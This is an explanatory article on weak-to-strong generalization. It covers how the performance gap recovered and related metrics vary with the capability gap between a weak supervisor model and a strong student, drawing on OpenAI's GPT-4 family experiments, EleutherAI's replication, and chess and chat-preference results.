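# How weak-to-strong gains vary with the capability gap between supervisor and student

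## Weak supervisors, strong students and how the gap between them is measured

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable machine learning model (the strong student) learns from the answers of a less capable one (the weak supervisor), including its mistakes, and ends up more accurate than the supervisor. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two. AI safety researchers study the effect as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expect to face, in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. That gap could be very large, so researchers want to know how the student's gain changes as the gap grows.

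Developers steer today's language models largely through human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when people no longer can. Their example was an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Its human supervisors could not reliably judge whether the code follows their intentions, or even whether it is safe to run. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, raises the same worry and notes that models already write vast amounts of code.

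It is difficult to test this directly with human supervisors and a student that outperforms them at everything. Human labels are slow to collect, and nobody can score the experiment without being able to evaluate the student's answers. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the humans and a larger one in place of the superhuman system, and chose tasks to which people already have the answers.

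It is not obvious that the student should gain anything. The usual argument that it can starts from how developers train language models. In pretraining, the long first phase, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In fine-tuning, a much shorter second phase, further training on examples of one task adapts the model to that task. A large pretrained model probably already has most of what it needs to answer, say, science questions. On this view, the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which task the student should perform, not teach it any science, and labels with many mistakes may be good enough for that.

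However, fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, so a student that fits them perfectly will also copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning on weak labels should end in perfect imitation and no gain. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, describes the tension in Bayesian terms, with training data that are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rule than for the true one, and a student whose prior favors the true one. Which rule the student learns presumably depends on how much data there is, how strong the prior is and what the mistakes look like. The size of the capability gap can affect at least the last two.

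### The three-step experiment

Nearly all work on the question uses the same design, which Burns and colleagues introduced:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task. This is the weak supervisor. Then have it answer a fresh set of questions, and keep its answers as the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those weak labels. This is the strong student.
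3. Fine-tune a second copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could have done with perfect supervision.

All three models then take the same test, marked against the correct answers.

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. Without the split, the supervisor would label questions whose answers it had already seen, and its labels would overstate its ability. These tasks use soft labels, which give the probability the supervisor assigns to each possible answer (80% yes, 20% no) instead of a bare "yes". The student therefore gets some information about where its supervisor is unsure. The student's training on these tasks stops at a point that depends on agreement with held-out weak labels, because a supervisor who lacks the correct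 answers could not use them to decide when to stop.

The simplest version of step 2, naive fine-tuning, trains the student on the weak labels with the ordinary loss and doesn't try to correct them. It is the baseline for every more sophisticated method. Experimenters can measure the ceiling in step 3 only because they chose tasks that people can already label correctly. Step 3 has no counterpart in the real problem, where the tasks are beyond human ability and correct labels aren't available.

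### Performance gap recovered, and why small gaps make it unreliable

Burns and colleagues condensed the three test scores into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and the student has covered 12 of them, so PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well with the faulty labels as it would have with correct ones.

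PGR can be computed from any score, not just accuracy. EleutherAI uses the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, uses error rates instead of accuracy. In the example, the errors are 40%, 28% and 20%, so PGR is (40 − 28)/(40 − 20), which is again 0.6.

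Most PGR values fall between 0 and 1, but the formula allows values outside that range. PGR is negative when the student ends up worse than its supervisor, and some published tables contain negative values, including those in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024). PGR can also exceed 1. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that the ceiling is not a true upper limit, because the supervisor may be right on questions that the student would get wrong even after training on correct labels.

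The formula fails if the supervisor beats the ceiling. With a supervisor at 80%, a ceiling at 78% and a student at 76%, PGR is (−4)/(−2) = 2, even though the student is worse than both. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases and leaves the corresponding table cells blank.

A more serious problem for studying how gains depend on the gap is that PGR divides by the gap. If the supervisor scores 79% and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 79.5% has a PGR of 0.5, but chance variation of half a point in the student's score could move that to 0 or 1. With the 20-point gap in the earlier example, the same half point would change PGR by only 0.025.

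In general, an error of e points in the student's score shifts PGR by e divided by the gap. The same error in either of the other two scores shifts PGR in the opposite direction, by about (1 − PGR) × e/gap for the supervisor's score and PGR × e/gap for the ceiling's. All three shifts grow as the gap shrinks.

Half a point is also a small amount of noise for a test score. A model with a true accuracy of 80% needs a test of about 6,400 questions to bring the standard error of its score down to half a point, and many tests are far shorter. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* uses 500 competition mathematics problems from MATH, so each problem is worth 0.2 points, and at a one-point gap a single problem would move PGR by 0.2. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because all three models take the same test, so the effect of an unusually easy or hard set of questions partly cancels. Random variation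 between training runs does not cancel in this way.

Researchers have dealt with this in different ways. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* lists PGR under three supervisors, concludes that the differences between them offer no meaningful insight, and relies on plain accuracy in the main text. EleutherAI set aside four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them, which left nothing to recover. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full write-up of the Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose their pair of models partly because the performance gap between them was substantial. Burns and colleagues plot the median PGR over their language tasks, so that a single extreme value has little effect.

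None of this removes the noise in PGR at small gaps. An apparent rise or fall in PGR as the gap widens is therefore weak evidence if it depends on the pairs with the smallest gaps.

### Three measures of the gap

So far "gap" has meant a difference in test scores. Researchers also measure the gap between two models by their size or by the resources used to train them, and these measures do not always agree.

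Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to pretrain a model. Burns and colleagues express each model's compute as a fraction of that used for GPT-4, OpenAI's largest model at the time. Their models span seven orders of magnitude in compute. Compute works well for comparing these models because they share a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, so they differ in little besides compute.

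Compute is often harder to establish for models from different developers, and many papers instead count parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) defines "weak" and "strong" purely by model size.

The gap in parameters and the gap in compute can differ a great deal. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to parameters times the number of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). EleutherAI uses a rule of thumb that developers increase tokens in proportion to parameters, so compute grows as the square of the parameter count. Its supervisor and student have half a billion and eight billion parameters, a factor of 16 in parameters or 256 in compute by this rule. The rule fails when a developer trains small models on as many tokens as large ones. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of training models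 on other models' outputs during pretraining, trains teachers and students on 50 billion tokens each in one set of experiments. There, a factor of 16 in parameters would also be a factor of about 16 in compute.

The remaining measure is task performance, the one used in the denominator of PGR. It depends on the task as well as the models, so it can rank supervisors differently than size does. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use two small supervisors, OLMo2-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B, with about 0.6 billion. The larger OLMo2-1B scores lower on their multiple-choice knowledge questions (43.1% against 52.6%) but higher on chess puzzles (28.5% against 6.9%).

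Even the sign of the gap can depend on the measure. *Great Models Think Alike* illustrates weak-to-strong training with a student at 60% accuracy, a supervisor at 70% and a trained student at 75%. The student has far more parameters than the supervisor but starts 10 points behind because, unlike the supervisor, it has not been trained on the task. PGR avoids this problem by comparing the supervisor with the ceiling, which is the student's performance after proper training, but "performance gap" in other papers may well mean the gap between the supervisor and the untrained student.

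Task performance looks like the most direct of the three, since it describes what the models do rather than how they were built. Work on distillation, where a student learns from a usually larger teacher, lends this some support. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a formula that predicts a student's loss (its average prediction error on text) from the student's parameter count, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's loss. Within the family of models studied, the teacher's loss captures the influence of both the teacher's size and its pretraining. However, the formula concerns pretraining and may not carry over to fine-tuning on a weak model's labels.

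A single score also captures only part of the capability gap. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a study of weaker judges who evaluate a stronger AI model's arguments, ranks its AI judges by their benchmark scores. It cautions that the eventual gap between people and superhuman systems would probably span many abilities, including logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Two models 20 points apart on one test could be close on another, as the two small supervisors show.

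### Recovery over the untrained student

PGR compares the student with its supervisor but doesn't account for how well the student performed before training on the weak labels. Anthropic's plain-language summary describes a PGR of 0 as the case in which the strong model shows no improvement and performs only as well as its teacher. Those are the same outcome only if the student started at the teacher's level. A large pretrained model can often answer questions reasonably well with only a prompt and no fine-tuning. If it already beats its supervisor this way, it could learn nothing from the weak labels, or even get worse, and still have a respectable PGR.

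Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a different ratio, which measures progress from the student's own starting point:

recovery over the untrained student = (student after weak training − student before) / (ceiling − student before)

The "recovery" percentage compares the benefit of weak labels with the benefit of the same number of correct labels. The formula does not include the supervisor's score, which matters only through the quality of the labels.

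The earlier example, with the supervisor at 60%, the trained student at 72% and the ceiling at 80%, shows how far the two ratios can part:

| Untrained student | Trained student | PGR | Recovery over the untrained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 60% | 72% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 72% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 74% | 72% | 0.60 | −0.33 |

PGR is the same in every row, but in the last row weak supervision left the student worse than it was before training. PGR measures whether a student can end up better than the supervisor that labelled its data, while recovery over the untrained student measures whether the labelling was worth doing. The second measure matters more as students grow, because a larger pretrained model tends to start from a higher score.

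The second ratio becomes unstable when the untrained student is already close to the ceiling, for the same reason that PGR does at small gaps. It also depends on how one tests the untrained model, because a pretrained model may have the relevant knowledge and still score badly if it does not produce answers in the required form. In the chess experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, every untrained model scores 0% under their evaluation, so the formula reduces to the trained student's score divided by the ceiling. Some of the measured recovery there may be the student learning how to write down a move.

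*Discrepancies are Virtue* adds a comparison that neither ratio covers. The correct labels used to train the supervisor could instead be used to train the strong model directly. The paper's "outperforming ratio" divides the error of a strong model trained this way by the error of the student trained on weak labels, counting only error above the unavoidable minimum in both cases. A value below 1 means that training the strong model directly works better than using a weak supervisor. This matters in practice to people who are short of labels. It is less relevant to the supervision of superhuman systems, where the few correct labels may all be for easy questions.

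### Three ways to widen a gap

An experimenter can widen the gap by enlarging the student, weakening the supervisor, or changing both.

Enlarging the student doesn't change the weak labels or the mistakes in them. A larger student has learned more in pretraining, which should help it avoid copying the mistakes, but it also has more capacity to learn them. Its ceiling and its untrained score normally rise too. Weakening the supervisor makes the labels worse without changing the student's ceiling or untrained score. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) varies the supervisor in this way, training the same student, Qwen-14B, once on labels from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and once on labels from Qwen-1.8B, a smaller model from the student's own family. Because the two supervisors come from different families, they may differ in the kind of mistakes they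 make as well as the number, and the student could find one kind easier to copy than the other.

Weakening the supervisor can widen the gap only until its labels stop carrying information about the task. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, this happens when the supervisor's accuracy falls to 50%, the level of guessing, and its probabilities are no more informative than its guesses. A student of any size would then have nothing to learn from the labels, which is why Wen and colleagues also required their weak model to do better than chance. Enlarging the student doesn't run into this limit, because it doesn't make the labels less informative.

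The same gap can come from a stronger student or a weaker supervisor, and the same PGR can then correspond to different final accuracies. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student's ceiling is 80%, and PGR is 0.6, so the trained student scores 72%. The gap widens from 20 to 25 points if a larger student raises the ceiling to 85%, or if a worse supervisor scores 55%. With PGR still at 0.6, the trained student would score 75% in the first case and 70% in the second, but a plot of PGR against the gap would show the same flat line for both. PGR can also fall while accuracy rises. If the larger student reached only 73%, it would still score one point higher than the original student, but PGR would drop to 0.52.

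Changing both models at once mixes these effects. A supervisor and student with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters have the same eight-fold gap as a pair with 4 and 32 billion, but the second student would normally learn from much better labels. One remedy is to train every combination of supervisor and student. Burns and colleagues pair students of many sizes with supervisors of many sizes, and *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* does the same for teachers and students with training tokens held fixed. Researchers can then measure the effect of a larger student separately from the effect of a smaller supervisor.

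Of these designs, enlarging the student most closely matches the problem that motivates the work, since people will stay roughly as capable as they are now while models improve. The match is not exact, because people will presumably also want to use more capable models on harder tasks, where human labels are worse and the supervisor is therefore weaker.

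## The GPT-4 family on language tasks: larger students recover more

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues published the first measurements of how the student's gain changes with the capability gap. Their largest student, GPT-4, is now several generations old. Their results created the expectation that a wider gap can help, which later studies have tried to confirm or explain.

### Ten million times the compute, and 22 yes-or-no tasks

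All the models were base models, which OpenAI had only pretrained on text. They belong to the GPT-4 family, which doesn't include the released models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor in this study is a member of the family with roughly GPT-2's ability. Burns and colleagues used supervisors with between about a ten-millionth and a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and students up to GPT-4 itself. At the widest gap, the student had about ten million times the supervisor's compute, or about 3,000 times its parameters if compute grows as the square of the parameter count.

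The tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, reading comprehension and the sentiment of short texts. Burns and colleagues turned all of them into yes-or-no questions. For example, they split a multiple-choice science question into pairs, each with the question and one proposed answer, and the model judged whether the answer was correct. They kept as many right pairs as wrong ones, and balanced any dataset in which one label made up more than 55% of the examples, so guessing scores 50% on every task. To make a language model answer yes or no, they replaced its last layer, which normally picks the next token, with a small classifier with two outputs.

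The researchers checked their methods against the correct answers many times during the project, which could have led them to methods that happen to suit these tests. To guard against this, they tuned the training settings only on smaller models and on eight of the datasets, so the GPT-4 results do not come from tuning on GPT-4.

### Recovery rises with the size of either model

With naive fine-tuning, students beat their supervisors at nearly every combination of sizes. The median PGR over the 22 tasks stayed above 20% even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. For the largest students, it was often above 50%. It rose with both student size and supervisor size.

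PGR went up when the compute gap widened because the student was larger, but went down when the gap widened because the supervisor was smaller. So the ratio of the two models' compute doesn't determine PGR by itself, even within one model family and one set of tasks.

GPT-4's own results show how much the supervisor matters. Under the smallest supervisor, its median PGR was about 25%. Under a GPT-2-level supervisor, Burns and colleagues say that naive fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the gap. (The GPT-2-level model is presumably well above the smallest one, or the two figures would conflict.)

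The gain in accuracy grows faster with student size than PGR does, because the ceiling normally rises too. Suppose a supervisor scores 65%. A small student with a ceiling of 75% and a PGR of 0.3 would reach 68%, a gain of 3 points. A larger student with a ceiling of 90% and a PGR of 0.5 would reach 77.5%, a gain of 12.5 points. PGR rises by two thirds in this example, while the gain more than quadruples. PGR is noisy at small gaps, but that probably doesn't explain why it rises with student size. For any one supervisor, it keeps rising up to the largest students, where the gap is widest and PGR is most reliable.

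These results don't show that larger students always recover more. In a side experiment with images, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise classifiers built on two stronger DINO vision models, which had learned from images without labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%.

| Student | Ceiling | Trained student | Gain over supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 4.1 points | 0.58 |
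| DINO ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 7.6 points | 0.42 |

The stronger student gained more points but recovered a smaller share of its gap. A comparison of two students with different architectures is weak evidence, but PGR on chess puzzles also fell as student size increased within the GPT-4 family.

### Single datasets stray far from the median

A median over 22 tasks can look smooth even when the results on individual tasks do not. The study's appendix plots each dataset separately, and the accuracy ranges vary widely. On one dataset, all the models, from smallest to largest, score between roughly 84% and 98%. On another the range is about 80% to 90%, and on a third it runs only from 50%, the chance level, to about 70%. Several others range from near 50% to around 90%.

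On the datasets with narrow ranges, two models of neighboring size may differ by only about a point, so their PGR is mostly noise. The median still gives these datasets the same weight as the others.

On some datasets, accuracy eventually falls as models grow, even when they are trained on correct labels. This is called inverse scaling. Past that point, a larger student is no longer stronger, so its performance gap with the supervisor shrinks even as the compute gap widens. Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their plots with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality, so readers can't tell which datasets behave this way or whether they have anything in common. The plots show that the trend varies between tasks, but readers can't check whether, say, ethics questions differ from science questions.

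Another complication is that PGR doesn't account for how well the student can do the task before fine-tuning. On seven of the tasks, Burns and colleagues also tried prompting, giving the model an instruction, and sometimes a few solved examples, but no further training. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but improved drastically for the largest. With five correctly solved examples in the prompt, the largest models were competitive with fine-tuned ones on many tasks. When those examples carried the weak supervisor's labels instead, the largest students did about as well as they did after naive fine-tuning on all the weak labels, or better.

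So the largest students needed very little supervision. This fits the view that weak labels mainly specify the task. It also suggests that some of the rise in PGR reflects knowledge that a short prompt would have brought out, and that recovery measured relative to the untrained student might well rise less steeply. Burns and colleagues think it very likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contained simple science questions like those in one of their datasets, which would make such knowledge easier to bring out than it may be in a superhuman model.

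### Larger students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes

Why would a larger student recover more from exactly the same faulty labels? Burns and colleagues looked at how often the student and the supervisor give the same answer on the test questions. On yes-or-no tasks, a little algebra ties this agreement to the student's gain in accuracy:

gain = (1 − a)(1 − m) − a(1 − r)

Here a is the supervisor's accuracy, m is the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats (the inherited error), and r is the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student repeats. The first product is the share of all answers that the supervisor gets wrong and the student gets right, and the second is the share that the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, a student that repeats 95% of its correct answers and 75% of its mistakes gains 4 points.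 If the student repeats only half of the mistakes, it gains 11.5 points.

After naive fine-tuning, students' agreement with their supervisors was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisors' accuracy. A flawless student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right, so agreement above that level means the student copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong.

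Burns and colleagues call it surprising that larger students repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. They had trained the students to imitate the supervisor and did not stop training early in this comparison, and a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. On yes-or-no tasks, though, the finding partly follows from the larger students' higher accuracy. If a larger student is more accurate and repeats the supervisor's correct answers about as often, it must repeat fewer of the wrong ones. The analysis also shows that the gain comes from corrected mistakes, and that larger students match the supervisor less closely in their probabilities as well as their final answers.

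They suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. They cite earlier research on distillation, which similarly found that students often fail to match a teacher's predictions even when they are large enough to do so. If they are right, the gain should depend on how easy the mistakes are to imitate, not only on how many there are.

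Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial supervisors on science questions. The student was a linear classifier that received all the internal features a mid-sized language model computes for a question. Each supervisor was the same kind of classifier but received only some of them (the first 300, for instance), so the student could in principle reproduce any supervisor's answers exactly. The student improved very little on its supervisors' accuracy, and it agreed with them much more often than they were correct. Burns and colleagues then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. No student can predict random flips, and the student became much more accurate than these labels. When they added random noise to the labels of the 300-feature supervisor, the student averaged out the noise but kept the systematic mistakes, ending up close to that supervisor's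 original accuracy.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also reports a more extreme test on the language models, in which every question was followed by a sentence stating the supervisor's answer. This made perfect imitation trivial, and average PGR under naive fine-tuning dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002, even though the weak labels were just as accurate as before.

Recovery therefore seems to rise with student size because the small models in these experiments make mistakes that are hard for the large ones to reproduce. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may instead be easy for future models to predict.

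### The confidence loss

A student trained only on weak labels also appears to hold more correct information than its answers show. On a subset of the tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the activations of such students. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy, noticeably better than the students' own answers. The same procedure gave 72% on models without any fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%.

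The confidence loss is an attempt to get at such knowledge without correct labels, by letting the student side with itself when it disagrees with the supervisor. For each batch of training questions, it works as follows:

1. The student gives each question x a probability f(x) that the answer is yes.
2. The method hardens this probability into a plain yes (1) or no (0), written f̂(x), by comparing it with a threshold. It sets the threshold so that exactly half of the batch comes out as yes, because half of the correct answers are yes.
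3. The loss then compares the student's probability with the weak label f_w(x) and with the student's own hardened answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is the cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, which grows as the student's probability moves away from the target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts, and setting α = 0 gives naive fine-tuning. Over the first fifth of training, α rises from 0 to a maximum of 0.5, or 0.75 for the largest students.

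The same loss can be written with a single target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x). Suppose the supervisor assigns yes a probability of 30%, and the student's answer, after hardening, is yes. Naive fine-tuning pulls the student towards 30%, but the target is 65% with α at 0.5 and 82.5% with α at 0.75. Once α reaches 0.5, the target never falls on the supervisor's side of 50% when the two disagree, even if the supervisor is certain, so the weak label can only make the student less confident.

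Siding with the student helps only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when their answers differ. A much more capable student probably is, but one about the same size as its supervisor may not be, in which case the method reinforces the student's own mistakes. Consistent with this, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for smaller students. It also helped little, or did harm, on some datasets with inverse scaling. On many others, the largest students recovered nearly the whole performance gap, even under the smallest supervisors. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Burns and colleagues say that GPT-4 trained this way under a GPT-2-level supervisor performs somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

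The confidence loss therefore makes the trend with student size steeper and removes much of the disadvantage of a very weak supervisor. However, the largest students trained with a higher maximum α, which gave the confidence loss more weight, so part of their extra gain could come from this setting rather than their size.

As expected, the confidence loss considerably lowered agreement between student and supervisor, mainly because students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed more with the correct answers, which it had never seen, than with the weak labels it had trained on. However, the method still depends on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to imitate. When each question stated the supervisor's answer, average PGR with the confidence loss was only about 0.05 (uncertainty about 0.11), compared with about 0.8 on the original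 questions.

Burns and colleagues tried many other remedies with little success, including several standard ways to keep a model from fitting its labels too closely. In one, they trained students only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once they reached 70% to 80%. The best method may therefore depend on how weak the supervisor is.

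Later tests of the confidence loss have mostly been less impressive. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) applied it to GPT-2 series models and found a slight improvement. It used a low α of 0.2 because small batches made the method unstable. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) used the loss in training for trustworthiness, with maximum α values from 0 to 1, and found that students tended to get worse as the maximum rose. Neither study had a student anywhere near GPT-4's scale, so their results don't contradict the original one at the widest gaps, but they do suggest that the method is a poor default for small and medium-sized students.

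The training method can affect PGR more than these small improvements suggest, so a curve of PGR against the capability gap reflects the method as much as the gap. In 2026, Anthropic reported that two of its researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents then found methods that reached 0.97 with the same supervisor and student.

### EleutherAI's replication at one gap

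OpenAI released code for these experiments but not the models, so other researchers have had to repeat them with open models. EleutherAI did so in 2024 with one pair, using Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Meta's Llama 3 8B as the student. It tested the pair on the original 22 datasets, one of them in two versions, and on two new ones.

The student beat its supervisor on each of the 21 datasets that had a performance gap to recover. The two models come from different companies, so the gain evidently doesn't depend on supervisor and student having learned from the same pretraining data, as they had in the GPT-4 family.

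EleutherAI used the confidence loss by default, with α at 0.5, but describes the evidence that it helped as weak. The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, and a fair coin would come up heads 16 or more times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. But tests that also take the size of each difference into account gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the confidence loss must have done worse by comparatively large margins on the other five datasets.

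The original curves roughly predict weak evidence for a pair of this size. EleutherAI estimated its models' positions on Burns and colleagues' compute scale, using its rule of thumb for compute and assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters. By this estimate, the student used about 16 millionths of GPT-4's compute and the supervisor about 0.06 millionths. In that region of the original plot, the confidence loss makes little difference. The estimate is rough, but even if it were off by a factor of ten, the student would still be far below GPT-4.

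The team also tried to improve on plain fine-tuning by having the trained student relabel its own training data and training a fresh copy on the new labels, and by using simple classifiers on the student's activations to filter or replace suspicious weak labels. Neither method helped consistently. The team suggests that plain fine-tuning may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but cautions that larger models could behave differently. At the widest gap in the GPT-4 family, however, the confidence loss roughly tripled the recovery, so plain fine-tuning clearly failed to bring out much of what the student knew.

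The replication thus confirms that students gain when the compute gap is about 256-fold by EleutherAI's own rule. It does not test whether the gain grows with the gap, because it uses only one supervisor and one student. The gap is the same for all 21 datasets, so the differences between their results come from the tasks. Testing the trend would take several students of increasing size under the same supervisor.

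## The same models on chess puzzles and chat preferences: the gain shrinks or stays small

On language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap. Burns and colleagues also tested the GPT-4 family on chess puzzles and people's preferences between chat answers, where this trend did not hold. Students still beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap on chess, and recovery on preferences was low regardless of the gap's size.

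The models came from one family, but the training recipe differed somewhat between tasks:

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Chat preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | yes or no | a chess move | the better of two answers |
| Weak labels | probabilities | one move | probabilities |
| Passes over the data | up to 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | on held-out weak labels | none | none |

The chess students trained on the faulty labels more times, and those labels did not show where the supervisor was unsure. These differences could explain some of the contrast between tasks.

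### Chess: recovery falls as the student grows

The puzzles come from lichess.org. Each starts from a position in a game and has a known best continuation, but the model only has to produce the first move. Its input is the list of all moves played so far, in standard chess notation. The supervisors trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions. The students trained on another 50,000, labelled with the supervisor's most likely move, and the test used 5,000 more.

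With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and students of every size had about the same accuracy. PGR rose substantially with supervisor size, and at small gaps it could exceed 40%. Under any one supervisor, however, it fell as the student grew. So on chess a wider gap went with lower recovery whichever of the two models changed, while on language tasks this happened only when the supervisor got smaller. (This is why crossing a large gap in several smaller steps helped on chess.)

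PGR can fall without larger students playing worse, because their ceiling is higher. On chess, accuracy flattened as students grew, and Burns and colleagues think it may even fall for the largest ones.

On the chess puzzles, some students with much weaker supervisors scored lower than the same model did without fine-tuning. Their recovery over the untrained student was therefore negative, though their PGR may still have been positive. A pretrained model can attempt a puzzle by continuing the game, because its pretraining data included chess games, all between players rated 1800 Elo or higher (roughly strong club players). Larger models do this better.

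### Chat preferences: about 10% at almost any gap

The preference task is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. Burns and colleagues studied only the reward model, using OpenAI's comparison data for ChatGPT.

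The reward model reads a conversation with one candidate answer and gives it a score s. It does the same for the other answer, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that a person prefers the second:

P(second answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₂ − s₁))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. In the weak-to-strong version, a small reward model supplies these probabilities as labels for a larger one.

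On chat preferences, students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the compute gap was fairly small. Unlike on chess, the share recovered did not fall as the compute gap widened. Burns and colleagues took the low recovery as evidence that naive reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

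Later experiments with open models gave mixed results. In the chat-preference test by Wen and colleagues, with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, most baseline methods reached a PGR of around 20%. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on six preference datasets and got naive PGRs from −89% to about 1,000%. The highest PGR came from a gain of only 0.82 points and was so large because the supervisor and ceiling were less than 0.1 points apart.

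The accuracy gains in that study are easier to interpret. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student beat its 1-billion-parameter supervisor by 1.0 to 4.9 points on all six datasets. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student beat its 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor on three datasets and did worse on the other three. The pair with the wider gap in parameters did better, but two pairs from different families can't establish a trend. The Llama models had also already been instruction-tuned, while the GPT-4 family models in the original experiments were base models.

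### Training on the unlabelled answers first

Burns and colleagues clearly improved results on preferences by fine-tuning the student to predict the text of the conversations and candidate answers before training it on weak labels. They included the answers that people had ranked worst but left out the rankings, so this step did not directly reveal any correct labels. They wanted to make the task more salient, meaning easier to draw out of what the student had already learned. Earlier research had found that a language model trained on online reviews develops a clear internal representation of sentiment without being given sentiment labels.

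The extra step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Because the step also improves a model trained on correct labels, Burns and colleagues applied it to the ceiling model too and measured the increase against this higher ceiling. PGR also rose when both the supervisor and the student had the extra step.

Some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned what good answers look like from text a weak supervisor could not have produced. To avoid this, Burns and colleagues suggest collecting answers only from weaker models, but they had not tried it.

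### At large gaps, students learn the task and then the mistakes

A model normally overfits by memorizing its training examples over many passes. Some of the preference students overfitted even though they saw each comparison only once. They learned the supervisor's pattern of mistakes, which they could pick up from some comparisons and apply to others.

When the compute gap was small, accuracy on the correct labels typically rose throughout training. At larger gaps it often rose at first, then started to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that a student close to its supervisor would have made many of the same mistakes anyway, so copying them lowers its accuracy less.

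To measure the damage, they checked each student against the correct labels during training and picked the best moment to stop. This would be impossible in the real problem, but it shows how much better timing could achieve:

| Task and method | Compared with | Extra PGR from perfect timing |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, naive | end of training | about 5 points |
| Language tasks, naive | end of training | 15 points |
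| Language tasks, naive | stopping on weak labels | 10 points |
| Language tasks, naive, large gaps only | stopping on weak labels | 15 points |
| Language tasks, confidence loss, large gaps only | stopping on weak labels | about 5 points |

These figures are probably a little too high, since the best point on a noisy curve is partly luck. Even so, on language tasks with large gaps, the confidence loss cut the possible gain from stopping training at the best point by about two thirds, presumably because it puts less pressure on the student to learn the supervisor's mistakes late in training.

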